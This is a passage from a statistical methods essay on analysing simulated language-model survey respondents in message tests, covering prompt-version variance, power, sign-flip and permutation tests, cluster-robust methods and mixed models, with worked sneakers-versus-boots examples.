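Helm and Priebe's algorithm draws patterns at random, so some p-values can fall below 5% by chance. If all five differences have the same sign, each random pattern has a 1 in 16 chance of being as extreme as the observed one. With 1,000 random patterns, the share that are this extreme is 5% or less only about 6% of the time. With 100 patterns, this happens 40% of the time, still too rarely to explain a rejection rate of 67%. To reach that rate, they would have had to draw about 20 patterns or fewer.

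Their program may instead have counted only patterns strictly more extreme than the observed one. Five differences with the same sign would then give a p-value of zero, and the false-positive rate would be 6.25%. Or the program may have relabelled all ten version averages instead of flipping five pairs, which would give an expected false-positive rate of 4.8%. That is the closest match to the measured 4.7%, but it is only weak evidence because all the surveys drew on the same sentences. These explanations are guesses, and deciding between them would require the code behind the results. If the program did relabel, the reported rates are plausible and the mistake is in the description of the test.

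With 10 respondents instead of 50, the average false-positive rate was 3.1%. Ties are a more likely reason than Helm and Priebe's explanation, the coarse p-values that five versions allow, because the surveys with 50 respondents had five versions too. Version averages based on few answers are often equal, especially in models that nearly always give the same answer, and these ties make a permutation test reject less often.

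### What limits the power

Whether the test detects a real preference depends on how much T, the mean difference between the messages, varies from survey to survey. In logit units, with separately written versions and the same preference in every respondent, its variance is

Var(T) ≈ 2σ_u²/M + 2σ_ε²/(NM) + 2σ_w²/(NMR).

Here σ_u² = ρ/γ is the variance of the shared shift, σ_ε² = (1 − ρ)/γ is the variance of the individual shifts, and σ_w² is the noise variance of a single answer, written v in the formula for r. The three terms are the parts of the variance of a respondent-level difference D_i, with the last two divided by N because T averages over the respondents.

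The first term depends on M but not on the number of respondents, so as that number grows, the other two terms vanish and the variance approaches 2σ_u²/M. The next table gives the highest power that adding respondents can achieve for σ_u² = 0.5 (ρ = 0.5 and γ = 1). The table approximates relabelling by an unpaired t-test. A preference of 0.5 logits raises a respondent's probability of "Yes" from 50% to 62%, and one of 1 logit raises it to 73%.

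| Versions per message | Maximum power, 0.5 logits | Maximum power, 1 logit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 50% |
| 8 | 26% | 75% |
| 20 | 59% | 99% |
| 32 | 80% | over 99% |

This contradicts Helm and Priebe's Theorem 3, which states that power approaches 1 as the number of respondents grows, even with a fixed number of versions. Their equations do imply this for six or more versions, because the shared shift cancels and, with enough respondents, every version-level difference takes the sign of the real preference. With five versions, the p-value would settle at 0.0625, and the power of the fully listed test would approach zero. When each message has its own versions, the shared shift does not cancel, and some differences may keep the wrong sign however many respondents there are.

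Psychologists face the same limit when participants respond to a sample of faces or words. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, analyse 15 experimental designs. In the one that matches a survey with unmatched versions, every participant responds to every item, but each item belongs to only one condition. If the real effect is half a standard deviation and there are four items per condition, their formula limits power to just under one half when items account for 10% of the variance, and about one fifth when they account for 30%, however many participants there are. With 16 items per condition, these limits rise to about 99% and 70%. Judd and colleagues write that many researchers assume enough participants will always ensure adequate power. They cite a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items.

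Medical researchers face this limit when they assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* (Guittet, Giraudeau and Ravaud, 2005) considers a trial with five clusters per treatment arm and an effect of half a standard deviation. If the correlation within clusters exceeds 0.079, no number of patients gives 80% power. In the simulated survey, the corresponding correlation is the shared shift's fraction of the variance of a single answer, excluding the respondents' baselines, which cancel. With σ_w² = 4, it is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 + 4), or 0.10.

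*Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a quick check. Each arm must have more clusters than the number of people it would need if everyone were independent, multiplied by the correlation within clusters. In the paper's example, a trial of support for breastfeeding had 20 teams of midwives per arm and aimed to raise the breastfeeding rate from 40% to 50%. If the mothers were independent, 385 per arm would give 80% power. At a correlation of 0.005 the product is about 2, so 20 teams are enough. At 0.07 it is about 27, so 20 teams could not reach 80% power however many mothers took part.

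The same check works for sneakers and boots. To detect a preference of 0.5 logits with 80% power, a researcher would need about 314 independent answers per message. Multiplying by 0.10 gives 31.4, so each message needs at least 32 versions. The number of versions needed is proportional to σ_u², which is estimated at 0.41/0.16, or about 2.6, for Qwen3-14B. Detecting a preference of 0.5 logits with that model would require roughly 160 versions per message.

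### Measured power

Helm and Priebe's comparison of sneakers with boots shows the same pattern. The table gives the percentage of surveys in which their permutation test rejected the null hypothesis. It omits Qwen3-0.6B, which always output "Yes".

| Model | N = 10, M = 5, R = 5 | N = 50, M = 5, R = 5 | N = 50, M = 5, R = 20 | N = 50, M = 20, R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 11% | 10% | 11% | 35% |
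| Ministral 8B | 16% | 16% | 16% | 67% |
| Ministral 14B | 47% | 49% | 49% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 15% | 17% | 17% | 57% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% | 66% | 67% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 28% | 29% | 90% |

Using five times as many respondents raised average power across these nine models only from 20% to 22%, and using four times as many replicates left it at 22%. Using four times as many versions raised it to 51%. A survey with only 10 respondents, 20 versions and five replicates still averaged 47% power. It takes 2,000 queries, whereas the survey with 50 respondents, five versions and 20 replicates takes 10,000 and has less than half the power.

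The absolute rates with five versions deserve some caution because of the uncertainty about the test. The rates with 20 versions have a different weakness because the boots list contained only 25 sentences, so any two of these surveys shared at least 15 of them. Surveys that overlap this much tend to give the same result, which pushes the measured rates towards 0% or 100%. Writing new sentences for each survey would probably give less extreme rates.

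Studies in which language models act as graders or solve tasks have also found that repetition helps little. In Kishore's simulated data, running one prompt five times raised a reliability coefficient, which is 1 for perfectly reliable scores, from 0.74 to 0.78. Running four different prompts once each raised it to 0.84. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a model fitted by Žatuchin in which going from one repeat to 20 raised a similar coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 within repeated runs on programming tasks. Unlimited repetition would remove 41% of a score's variance at the lowest correlation and 5% at the highest.

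Extra queries are sometimes more useful for adding test items than for adding prompts, though. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides a query budget among test items, prompts and repetitions. Items accounted for about 80% of the variance in that study, so its planning method added items first and added prompts only after using all 200 items. A message test has a single question, and the subtraction removes the most obvious difference between its shoppers, which is how readily they say "Yes". This leaves prompt versions as the largest source of variance.

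### Spending a fixed budget

A survey of two messages takes 2NMR queries. If the researcher fixes that number, the last term of Var(T) is fixed too, because its denominator is NMR. Using a single replicate makes N × M as large as possible, which minimises the second term. To minimise the first term, the researcher would then use as many versions as they can write.

Helm and Priebe simulated eight ways to divide a budget. The ratio 1:10:1, with equal numbers of respondents and replicates and ten times as many versions, gave the highest power in nearly all their settings. Power fell substantially when they raised ρ, as the formula predicts, but depended only modestly on γ. The modest effect of γ is harder to explain, because lowering γ from 1 to 0.1 multiplied the variance of the shared shift by ten, while raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplied it by five.

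The next table shows several ways to divide the original survey's 2,500 queries. It assumes a preference of 0.5 logits, ρ = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ_w² = 4, and again uses the t-test approximation.

| Respondents N | Versions M | Replicates R | Var(T) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 0.210 | 16% |
| 250 | 5 | 1 | 0.207 | 16% |
| 125 | 10 | 1 | 0.107 | 30% |
| 50 | 25 | 1 | 0.047 | 62% |
| 5 | 50 | 5 | 0.030 | 81% |
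| 25 | 50 | 1 | 0.027 | 85% |

The row with five respondents is the 1:10:1 allocation. Using 25 respondents with one replicate each, instead of five with five replicates each, raises the power slightly without adding responses. The larger group also represents a varied population better.

Twenty-five shoppers may still be too few if shoppers differ in what they prefer. The researcher can add shoppers without using fewer versions, because the shoppers need not all read the same ones. Judd and colleagues recommend such a design when each participant can respond to only a few items. The researcher could divide 250 shoppers into ten groups of 25 and give each group its own five versions of each message. Every shopper answers ten queries, so the total is again 2,500. The survey covers 50 versions per message, each read by 25 shoppers, and Var(T) is still 0.027. To keep the shoppers' baselines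 from affecting the result, the analyst pairs each sneaker version with a boots version that the same group read, and flips the signs of the 50 differences.

Finding 50 suitable sentences may be harder than paying for the queries. Kishore advises using six to ten paraphrases and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent, and warns that near-identical paraphrases conceal the effect of wording. If the 50 sentences were ten sentences with five trivial variants each, the shared shift would average out only as much as it would with ten, and the power would be about 30% instead of 85%. Helm and Priebe's language model seems to have been running short of distinct sentences about boots after 24, since the last on its list is "I'm thinking about buying boots, specifically a pair."

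## When does the sign-flip test itself go wrong?

The sign-flip test accounts for chance in the choice of wordings but not in the choice of respondents. Suppose half of a large simulated population is 30 percentage points more likely to answer "Yes" for sneakers than for boots, and the other half is 30 points more likely to answer "Yes" for boots. The average difference across the population is zero, so the null hypothesis that Helm and Priebe set out to test is true. But a random sample of ten respondents splits evenly between the two groups only about a quarter of the time.

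If seven of the ten prefer sneakers and three prefer boots, the group prefers sneakers by 12 points on average. All ten respondents read every version, so those 12 points are part of every version-level difference d_j. If differences in wording give the d_j a standard deviation of 10 points, the mean of 20 differences has a standard error of only 2.2 points, and the test will almost certainly reject the null hypothesis. About a third of surveys have a split at least this uneven.

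### The sign test's error in reverse

The sign test fails because all the respondents read the same sentences, which makes the D_i move together. The d_j in the sign-flip test also move together, because the same respondents read every sentence. A small p-value from the sign-flip test indicates that these ten respondents would still favour sneakers if they read new sentences, but not that ten new respondents would.

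Helm and Priebe's proof does not cover this because their equations give every respondent the same preference β₁, so when β₁ is zero, nobody prefers either product. Their stated null hypothesis is broader, requiring only that the preferences average to zero.

To calculate the error, let τ² be the variance of the respondents' true preferences and V the variance of d_j from everything else, mainly the shared shift. The average preference of N sampled respondents has variance τ²/N. Averaging over versions doesn't reduce it, because it is the same in every version:

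Var(T) = τ²/N + V/M.

Random sign flips treat the group's preference as if it were a separate draw for each version. On average, they produce a variance of (V + τ²/N)/M. The true variance is larger by the factor

(V + Mτ²/N)/(V + τ²/N).

In the example, V = 0.01, τ² = 0.09, M = 20 and N = 10, so the factor is 0.19/0.019, or 10. The next table assumes normally distributed preferences and shifts, and approximates the sign-flip test by a t-test.

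| Respondents N | True variance ÷ assumed variance | Size at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 64% |
| 50 | 3.9 | 34% |
| 200 | 1.8 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 7% |

Applying the factor of 10 directly to a normal cut-off would give a size of 54% in the first row. This underestimates the actual size because the variance of the flips differs between surveys. When the group's average preference is small, the flips vary less than usual, so a small preference is enough for rejection.

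Adding respondents reduces this error, but adding versions increases it. With 100 respondents, the size is about 23% for 20 versions and 40% for 50. Matching the versions also increases the error, because it reduces V and leaves τ² unchanged. With separately written versions, ρ = 0.5 and γ = 1, V is at least 0.06, and ten respondents with 20 versions give a size of about 30% instead of 64%. The choice of respondents therefore matters more when a researcher has removed the effects of wording.

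This changes the advice on budgets. The 1:10:1 allocation, with five respondents, 50 versions and five replicates, had high power when all respondents shared one preference, but if preferences vary as in the example, the test rejects a true null hypothesis more than half the time. Using 25 respondents with one replicate each lowers that rate to about 26%.

The design with ten separate groups of 25 shoppers, each with its own five versions, does much better. Even if the analyst flips the 50 differences one by one, the size is only about 7%. Averaging the five differences in each group and flipping the ten group averages removes most of the remaining error, because no two groups share respondents or wordings. (A statistical model that treats both respondents and versions as random can allow for both sources of chance without separate groups.)

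### Why the sneakers check cannot detect it

Helm and Priebe compared two halves of the sneaker list, so no shopper could prefer one kind of product to the other, and τ² was zero by design. The sign-flip test's low rejection rates in this comparison are therefore no evidence about surveys in which respondents disagree.

A researcher can estimate τ² from the actual comparison by calculating each respondent's D_i separately for the odd-numbered and even-numbered versions. The covariance between the two sets of D_i across respondents is roughly τ², because individual shifts and random answers are unrelated between the two halves and a shared shift moves all respondents in the same direction. If the covariance is close to zero, flipping versions is safe in this respect. Otherwise, keeping the size near 7% takes about five or six times Mτ²/V respondents. The table's figure of 1,000 comes from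 this formula.

Whether a correction is needed depends on whom the conclusion is about. A company might divide its customers into ten segments and simulate one respondent for each. If it only wants to know what those ten favour on average, it needs no correction because it isn't generalising to a wider population. If a company instead draws ten descriptions from a database of a million customers to learn about all of them, it has to account for chance differences in which customers are drawn.

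The 100 shoppers in Helm and Priebe's survey fit neither case well. Mistral Small generated them, so they are a sample only of the shoppers it tends to generate. Even a test that handled both respondents and versions correctly would support conclusions only about that population, which a shoe company has no obvious reason to care about.

### Related versions

The test also requires the versions to be independent. If a model associates "trainers" with British shoppers, the eleven sneaker sentences that use the word may gain or lose "Yes" answers together. They would provide less information about the effect of wording than eleven unrelated sentences.

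Suppose 20 matched versions form five families of four, and the differences within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and a test that flips the 20 differences separately rejects a true null hypothesis about 23% of the time. Averaging the differences within each family and flipping the signs of those averages corrects this, but it leaves only five units, one fewer than the minimum needed to reject at the 5% level.

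Comparing sneakers with sneakers cannot reveal this problem either. Helm and Priebe split one list in two. If the split is random, each "trainers" sentence could have landed in either half, so swapping the halves' labels is valid even if the sentences are closely related. In the comparison with boots, the "trainers" sentences are not randomly assigned, because they all belong to the sneakers message.

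If we group the sentences by product name, the sneaker list has four families ("sneakers", "trainers", the athletic shoes and the running shoes), and the boots list has one. There are only five ways to choose which family is the boots family, so relabelling whole families cannot give a p-value below 0.2. Collecting more data from these 75 sentences therefore could not establish a preference that holds across different names for the products.

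The sneaker sentences also share openings. Eleven begin "I'd like to" and six begin "I'm considering". "I'm considering buying some athletic footwear" resembles some sentences in its opening and others in its product name, so no way of dividing the sentences into families makes the families independent.

The problem is easier to avoid when writing the versions. If the company already knows its advertisement will say "sneakers", the name is part of the message and should stay fixed. The researcher can then write 20 distinct openings, use each with both products, and flip the openings. If the name is still undecided, the researcher needs several names for each product.

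### Lopsided differences

The sign-flip test also assumes that the d_j are symmetric around zero. Separately written versions meet this condition if both messages' versions come from the same distribution, because the difference between two such draws is symmetric even when the distribution is not. With matched versions, the d_j may not be symmetric.

Suppose five in six openings favour sneakers by 2 points, while one in six, perhaps "I'm on the hunt for", favours boots by 10, so the average preference is zero. In a survey with six versions, there is a 33% chance, (5/6)⁶, that all six favour sneakers, and the test then rejects with a p-value of 0.031. With 20 versions, it still wrongly rejects 13% of the time. The openings that favour boots are rare, so a small survey often misses them and appears to show a consistent preference for sneakers.

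In *Randomization Tests under an Approximate Symmetry Assumption*, Canay, Romano and Shaikh (2017) examine how much asymmetry matters when there is a small, fixed number of clusters and an estimate for each one. If the joint distribution of these estimates becomes symmetric as the clusters grow, the size of the sign-flip test approaches its level, even if the number of clusters stays fixed. In a survey where each cluster is a village, the average over many residents is roughly normal, and so roughly symmetric, provided that the residents' answers are not too strongly dependent on each other.

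Adding respondents to a simulated survey does not make the differences symmetric. As N grows, d_j converges to the effect of version j, which is a single draw from a distribution that may be lopsided. In the example, a million shoppers would still produce differences of +2 and −10. Symmetry has to come from averaging over versions. The analyst can average the differences in blocks of several unrelated versions and flip the sign of each block's average, although this leaves fewer units to flip. With many versions, T itself becomes nearly normal, and the ordinary sign-flip test approaches the correct size without blocks.

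### Wordings that change the offer

All these calculations assume that the versions mean the same thing, but some of the sneaker sentences arguably don't. A customer who is "looking to add sneakers to my collection" may be a collector, who might want a rare pair that few others would wear. In other sentences, the customer asks for "comfortable athletic shoes" or "stylish sneakers". A shopper who wants comfort but doesn't care about style could sensibly answer these two differently.

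If such sentences are scattered at random across both messages, they add to V and reduce the test's power. They do more harm if they are concentrated in one message. Seven of the 25 boots sentences present the customer as unusually determined, with phrases such as "I need to buy", "I'm set on purchasing" and "I'm eager to buy". No sneaker sentence is as insistent. The sneaker list has adjectives such as "stylish" and "comfortable", while the only adjective the boots list applies to boots is "new".

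If insistent wording raised the "Yes" rate by 10 points, boots would gain 7/25 × 10 = 2.8 points on average. The sign-flip test cannot separate this gain from a preference for boots. Writing more sentences in the same style would make the test more likely to reject, because the gain would stay at 2.8 points while the standard error shrank. The sneakers check also misses this problem, because the two halves of the sneaker list have roughly the same mixture of sentences.

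Helm and Priebe had Mistral Small check its own sentences for equivalence. A person comparing the two lists would probably have noticed the difference in tone. Using the same openings for both products would have prevented that difference, though even identical words can change meaning with the product, as "casual" does when it describes an ordinary sneaker but a particular style of boot. The researcher should remove doubtful sentences before seeing any answers, because afterward it is too easy to find fault with the sentences that spoil a result.

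### What a valid p-value leaves open

If the researcher has solved all these problems, a small p-value is good evidence that the model's answers favour one message. Real customers may still favour the other, and no test on simulated answers can rule this out.

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, compares simulated answers with those of real members of Pew's American Trends Panel. The simulated answers differed from the real ones by an average of 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions, according to *Pew test finds AI survey stand-ins miss public opinion by 12 points* (2026), a news report on the study. The estimates were especially poor for Republicans and Black adults. A separate chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), reports that simulated respondents exaggerated differences between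 demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal.

For comparison, sampling error on a single percentage is usually within about three points in a random sample of 1,000 people, and a larger sample reduces it. A larger simulated sample doesn't reduce the 12-point error in the same way. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report that going from 500 to 5,000 simulated respondents reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Their simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. They published the report through Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the result. Still, the finding about sample size is what one would expect if all the simulated respondents share the model's errors.

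A message test compares two answers, so an error that raises both equally would cancel. Pew's 12 points therefore don't estimate the error in a comparison of sneakers with boots. Evidence on simulated experiments is more relevant, but mixed. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025) cites a study of 70 nationally representative American experiments in which GPT-4's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones but were generally too large. It also cites a study in which simulations of 11 behavioural economics experiments reproduced only about half of the effects.

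Gui and Toubia's experiment shows how a comparison can go wrong even when the researcher changes only one thing. They chose 40 grocery products and varied each one's price from zero to twice its normal price in 11 steps. At every price, they asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 50 times whether it would buy the product. They also asked 1,000 people about the products and excluded nine of them under rules set in advance. The people's demand fell as the price rose. The simulated demand first rose and then fell, even when they left out the price of zero.

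Before simulating any purchases, Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in details that the prompt left open. When the price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's previous purchase and for a competing product. In a real experiment, randomly changing the price cannot affect what competitors charge or what the customer paid last time. But the model has to make up a simulated customer's past and the rest of the store, and it infers both from the price. The low-price and high-price conditions therefore differ in more than the price being tested.

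The same could happen with sneakers and boots. A model might answer questions about boots as if it were winter and questions about sneakers as if it were summer. The difference in season would affect the answers for every respondent and every wording, so its effect would look exactly like a real preference between the shoes.

Gui and Toubia added demographic descriptions of the customers, much like those of the simulated shoppers, which improved the demand curve but did not fully correct it. They also warn that a model can give details stated in a prompt more attention than a real shopper would. They prefer to tell the model about the experiment's design and that only the price varies. This improved the results for every model they tested, including models that reason before answering.

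Helm and Priebe argue against showing both messages in one query, because models react to the order of options and the researcher would have to ask in both orders. A researcher could keep the queries separate and still state in each that the survey compares two products under otherwise identical conditions. Only a comparison with real customers could show whether this makes the simulated preference more accurate.

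## What other methods deal with the shared shift?

The sign test, the signed-rank test and the t-test over-reject when an analyst applies them to respondents who all read the same sentences. The analyst can apply them to prompt versions instead. In the eight-version survey, the version-level differences were +10, +4, −2, +7, +12, +5, −3 and +6 percentage points, with a mean of 4.875.

### Familiar tests with versions as the unit

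Six of the eight versions favour sneakers. The chance of six or more heads in eight tosses is (28 + 8 + 1)/256, or 0.145, and doubling it gives the sign test's p-value of 0.29. Seven out of eight would give 0.07, so the test rejects only if all eight versions agree.

The signed-rank test also uses the sizes of the differences. The two versions favouring boots have the smallest differences, so they hold ranks 1 and 2, which sum to 3. Of the 256 ways to assign eight ranks to the two messages, five give boots a sum of 3 or less: no ranks, rank 1, 2 or 3 alone, or ranks 1 and 2 together. Doubling for the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of 10/256, or 0.039.

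For the t-test, the squared deviations from the mean add up to 192.9. Dividing by 7 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 5.25 points, and dividing that by √8 gives a standard error of 1.86. The mean is 2.63 standard errors from zero, so the p-value with 7 degrees of freedom is 0.034.

| Test on versions | p-value | Fewest matched versions that can give p ≤ 0.05 | Assumption besides independent versions |
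|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 0.29 | 6 | Each version is equally likely to favour either message |
| Signed-rank test | 0.039 | 6 | Differences are symmetric around zero |
| Sign-flip test | 0.047 | 6 | Differences are symmetric around zero |
| t-test | 0.034 | 2 | Differences are normally distributed |

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* reports both the sign-flip and the signed-rank test for the same differences, on the grounds that a conclusion is more credible if it holds under different assumptions. But the two tests share their main assumptions, so both can be wrong if the differences are lopsided or the versions are related. Running both mainly shows whether one or two very large differences determine the result.

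Only the t-test can reject with five versions. If the five differences were +10, +4, +7, +12 and +5, the sign-flip test would give a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest it can reach, while the t-test would give 0.007. The sign-flip test compares the observed mean only with the 32 means produced by flipping the signs of these five numbers. The t-test assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, and five draws from one centred on zero would very rarely fall so close together and so far to one side.

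A t-test doesn't require the differences to have equal variances. Ibragimov and Müller, in *t−statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, build on a 2005 theorem by Bakirov and Székely. If the observations are independent and normal with the same mean, a two-sided t-test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time, however unequal the variances are and even with only two observations. The theorem also covers some heavier-tailed distributions, including the Laplace and Student's t. So the analyst can divide the data into independent groups, estimate the effect in each and run a t-test on the estimates. With 20 versions in five families of related wordings, a two-sided sign-flip test on the five family averages can never be significant at the 5% level, but a t-test on them can.

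This freedom depends on the shape of the distribution. Ibragimov and Müller justify normality by averaging many observations within each group, but adding respondents does not make the effects of wordings normal or symmetric. In the earlier lopsided case, five in six openings favour sneakers by 2 points and the rest favour boots by 10. With five versions, there is a 40% chance, (5/6)⁵, that all of them favour sneakers by about 2 points. When that happens and there are enough respondents to make the differences precise, the five differences will be almost identical, and the t-test will reject a true null hypothesis with a very small p-value.

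Hagemann's *Permutation Inference with a Finite Number of Heterogeneous Clusters* keeps the relabelling test but lowers the cut-off to allow for separately written versions whose spreads differ. The method needs at least six versions per message for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and it assumes that the averages follow a normal distribution or certain heavier-tailed ones. With eight versions of each message, the one-sided p-value must be 0.0153 or less instead of 0.025. In the eight-version survey, the p-value is 158/12,870, or 0.0123, so the result stays significant.

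### Cluster-robust standard errors

Economists usually handle correlated observations with a regression and cluster-robust standard errors. In the eight-version survey, the analyst would regress all 16,000 answers on an indicator for the message, which again gives an estimated effect of 4.875 points. An ordinary standard error would assume that all the answers are independent. A cluster-robust standard error assumes independence only between groups and allows any correlation within a group, which here is the 2,000 answers to one matched pair of versions.

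The calculation sums the residuals within each cluster before squaring them, which preserves the part they share. When every version has the same number of answers, version j contributes (d_j − T)/M to the error in T. The squares of these contributions sum to 192.9/64, or 3.01. Multiplying this by 8/7, the usual small-sample correction, and taking the square root gives 1.86, the same standard error as in the t-test.

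The test rejects too often if the analyst then uses the large-sample cut-off of 1.96, which assumes that the standard error is known almost exactly. The p-value falls from 0.034 to 0.009. When the differences are normally distributed, this procedure rejects a true null hypothesis about 9% of the time with eight versions and 12% with five. Using the t distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom corrects the over-rejection in this balanced survey.

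Tests with clustered standard errors may reject a true null hypothesis too often when the clusters differ. In slides on their method, Ibragimov and Müller (2008) report simulated regressions with ten clusters. Tests with clustered standard errors rejected a true null in 4.9% to 14.7% of cases, depending on the correlation within clusters and on whether the variances were equal. A t-test on ten separate estimates rejected it in 3.8% to 5.0% of cases.

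MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, describe three forms of the standard error and report that the jackknife form, which recomputes the estimate with each cluster left out in turn, usually gives the most reliable tests. In the balanced survey it again gives 1.86, but it can help when some message versions have many more answers than others. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) found jackknife methods remarkably robust to unequal cluster sizes, but its simulations had 50 clusters, and most message surveys have far fewer versions. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises against conventional cluster-robust standard errors when there are few clusters.

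### Methods that flip or rank whole clusters

The wild cluster bootstrap is a popular method when there are few clusters. The analyst fits the regression with the effect fixed at zero, as the null hypothesis requires, and keeps the residuals. For each cluster, the analyst tosses a coin to decide whether to reverse the signs of all its residuals, then re-estimates the effect from the altered data. The analyst repeats this many times and compares the original estimate with the simulated ones.

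This is close to the sign-flip test, and the two can be identical for matched versions. If the regression estimates only the mean of the version-level differences, setting that mean to zero makes the residuals equal to the differences. Reversing a cluster's sign then changes d_j to −d_j, and the p-value is again 0.047. Dividing the mean by its standard error doesn't change the p-value, because sign flips leave the sum of the squared differences unchanged, so the mean and the t-statistic rank the sign patterns in the same order.

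The bootstrap is more useful when the regression has other variables, but its validity is then harder to establish. Canay, Santos and Shaikh (2018), in *The wild bootstrap with a "small" number of "large" clusters*, prove that the simplest form of the bootstrap test has a rejection rate between α − 1/2^(q−1) and the level α when each of the q clusters is large. With five clusters the lower limit is negative, so the test may never reject, as happens with five matched versions. The proof requires the explanatory variables to behave similarly in every cluster. Matched versions meet this requirement because each cluster has equal numbers of answers about both products, but separately written versions do not, because each cluster concerns only sneakers or only boots.

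Medical statisticians have adapted the signed-rank test to clusters such as a patient's two eyes. Rosner, Glynn and Lee (2006), in *The Wilcoxon Signed Rank Test for Paired Comparisons of Clustered Data*, keep each eye as a separate observation but randomise by person. In a message survey with 50 respondents and eight versions, the analyst would compute a difference for each respondent under each version, rank all 400 by absolute size, and reverse the signs of each version's 50 differences together. Ranking limits the influence of respondents with extreme reactions, but the test still has only eight versions to randomise.

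Datta and Satten's *A signed-rank test for clustered data* addresses clusters whose size is related to the outcome. Their method is based on resampling within clusters, which gives a large cluster no more weight than a small one. In their simulation of such data, four other signed-rank tests failed to keep the correct Type I error rate. A message survey has clusters of equal size by design, but the analyst may discard answers that are neither "Yes" nor "No". If an unappealing sentence produces more unusable answers, the number of usable answers would be related to the preference, and this method would be worth its extra complexity.

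### Mixed models

When versions are the only clusters, none of these methods accounts for chance in which respondents were chosen, which matters when respondents have different preferences. A mixed model accounts for chance in both versions and respondents. It combines fixed effects, such as the average preference, with random effects, which it treats as draws from a distribution.

Let x be ½ for a question about sneakers and −½ for one about boots. For matched versions, a suitable model is

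logit P("Yes") = μ + βx + a_i + b_i x + u_j + h_j x.

Here β is the average preference for sneakers. Respondent i has a general readiness to say "Yes", a_i, and a personal deviation from the average preference, b_i. Version j shifts the answers to both messages by u_j and the preference between them by h_j. These four random terms have mean zero and usually follow normal distributions. With several replicates, the model also needs a random term for each combination of respondent and version, and another for that combination's interaction with x, because replicates of the same combination share these shifts.

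Statisticians call a_i and u_j random intercepts and b_i and h_j random slopes. The slopes are essential because both intercepts cancel in the comparison of sneakers with boots. A model with only intercepts therefore treats everything left in that comparison as the independent randomness of single answers.

Helm and Priebe's equations amount to a mixed model without either slope, except that their baselines follow a Beta distribution. The shared shift cancels in these equations because they include neither slope.

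When versions are written separately, each one belongs to a single message, so h_j has no separate meaning. The version intercept u_j no longer cancels, and it accounts for the shift. The model still needs a slope for respondents, because they all answer about both products.

In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six language models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. A random intercept for the subject added little because every model had answered questions in every subject. Adding an intercept for each question lowered the standard error of a difference from 0.0157 to 0.0130. But the recommended statistical model still has no slope for the subject, so it does not let the gap between two language models vary by subject.

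### A version of the mixed model for hand calculation

In a balanced survey, the analyst can get the main result without special software by working with percentages instead of logits. Let s_D² be the variance of the N respondent-level differences, s_d² the variance of the M version-level differences, and s_e² the variance left in the individual respondent-by-version differences after removing both averages. The estimated variance of T is

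s_D²/N + s_d²/M − s_e²/(NM).

The first two terms are the squared standard errors from a t-test on respondents and a t-test on versions. Both include the variance from individual shifts and from the randomness of single answers, so the last term subtracts the duplicate.

Suppose the 50 respondent-level differences in the eight-version survey have a standard deviation of 15 points. Their squared standard error is 225/50, or 4.5, and the versions contribute 3.4. The duplicate is about 0.6 if it consists only of the randomness of single answers. The next table shows how the result depends on which slopes the analyst includes.

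| Random slopes included | Standard error (points) | T ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| Respondents only | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Versions only | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Respondents and versions | 2.7 | 1.8 |

The preference is significant at the 5% level in every row except the last, and only the last row supports a conclusion about new shoppers reading new sentences. In the earlier case of ten respondents who split seven to three, the standard error rises from 2.2 to 9.7 points, and the apparent 12-point preference is no longer significant.

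Two-way clustering, by respondent and by version, follows the same arithmetic and has the same weakness with few clusters. In one of Ibragimov and Müller's simulations, 50 individuals appeared in 25 periods, and each period had a shock that affected all of them. Two-way clustering rejected a true null hypothesis 9.3% of the time, even with no correlation between periods.

### Words as a random sample

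Psychologists recognised the need to treat wordings as random long before language models existed. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) credits Clark with first describing the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. A researcher might show many participants the same few nouns and verbs, find a difference and draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. If the analysis treats only the participants as a sample, it does not account for the possibility that the difference comes from those particular words. Psycholinguists later adopted mixed models to avoid this error.

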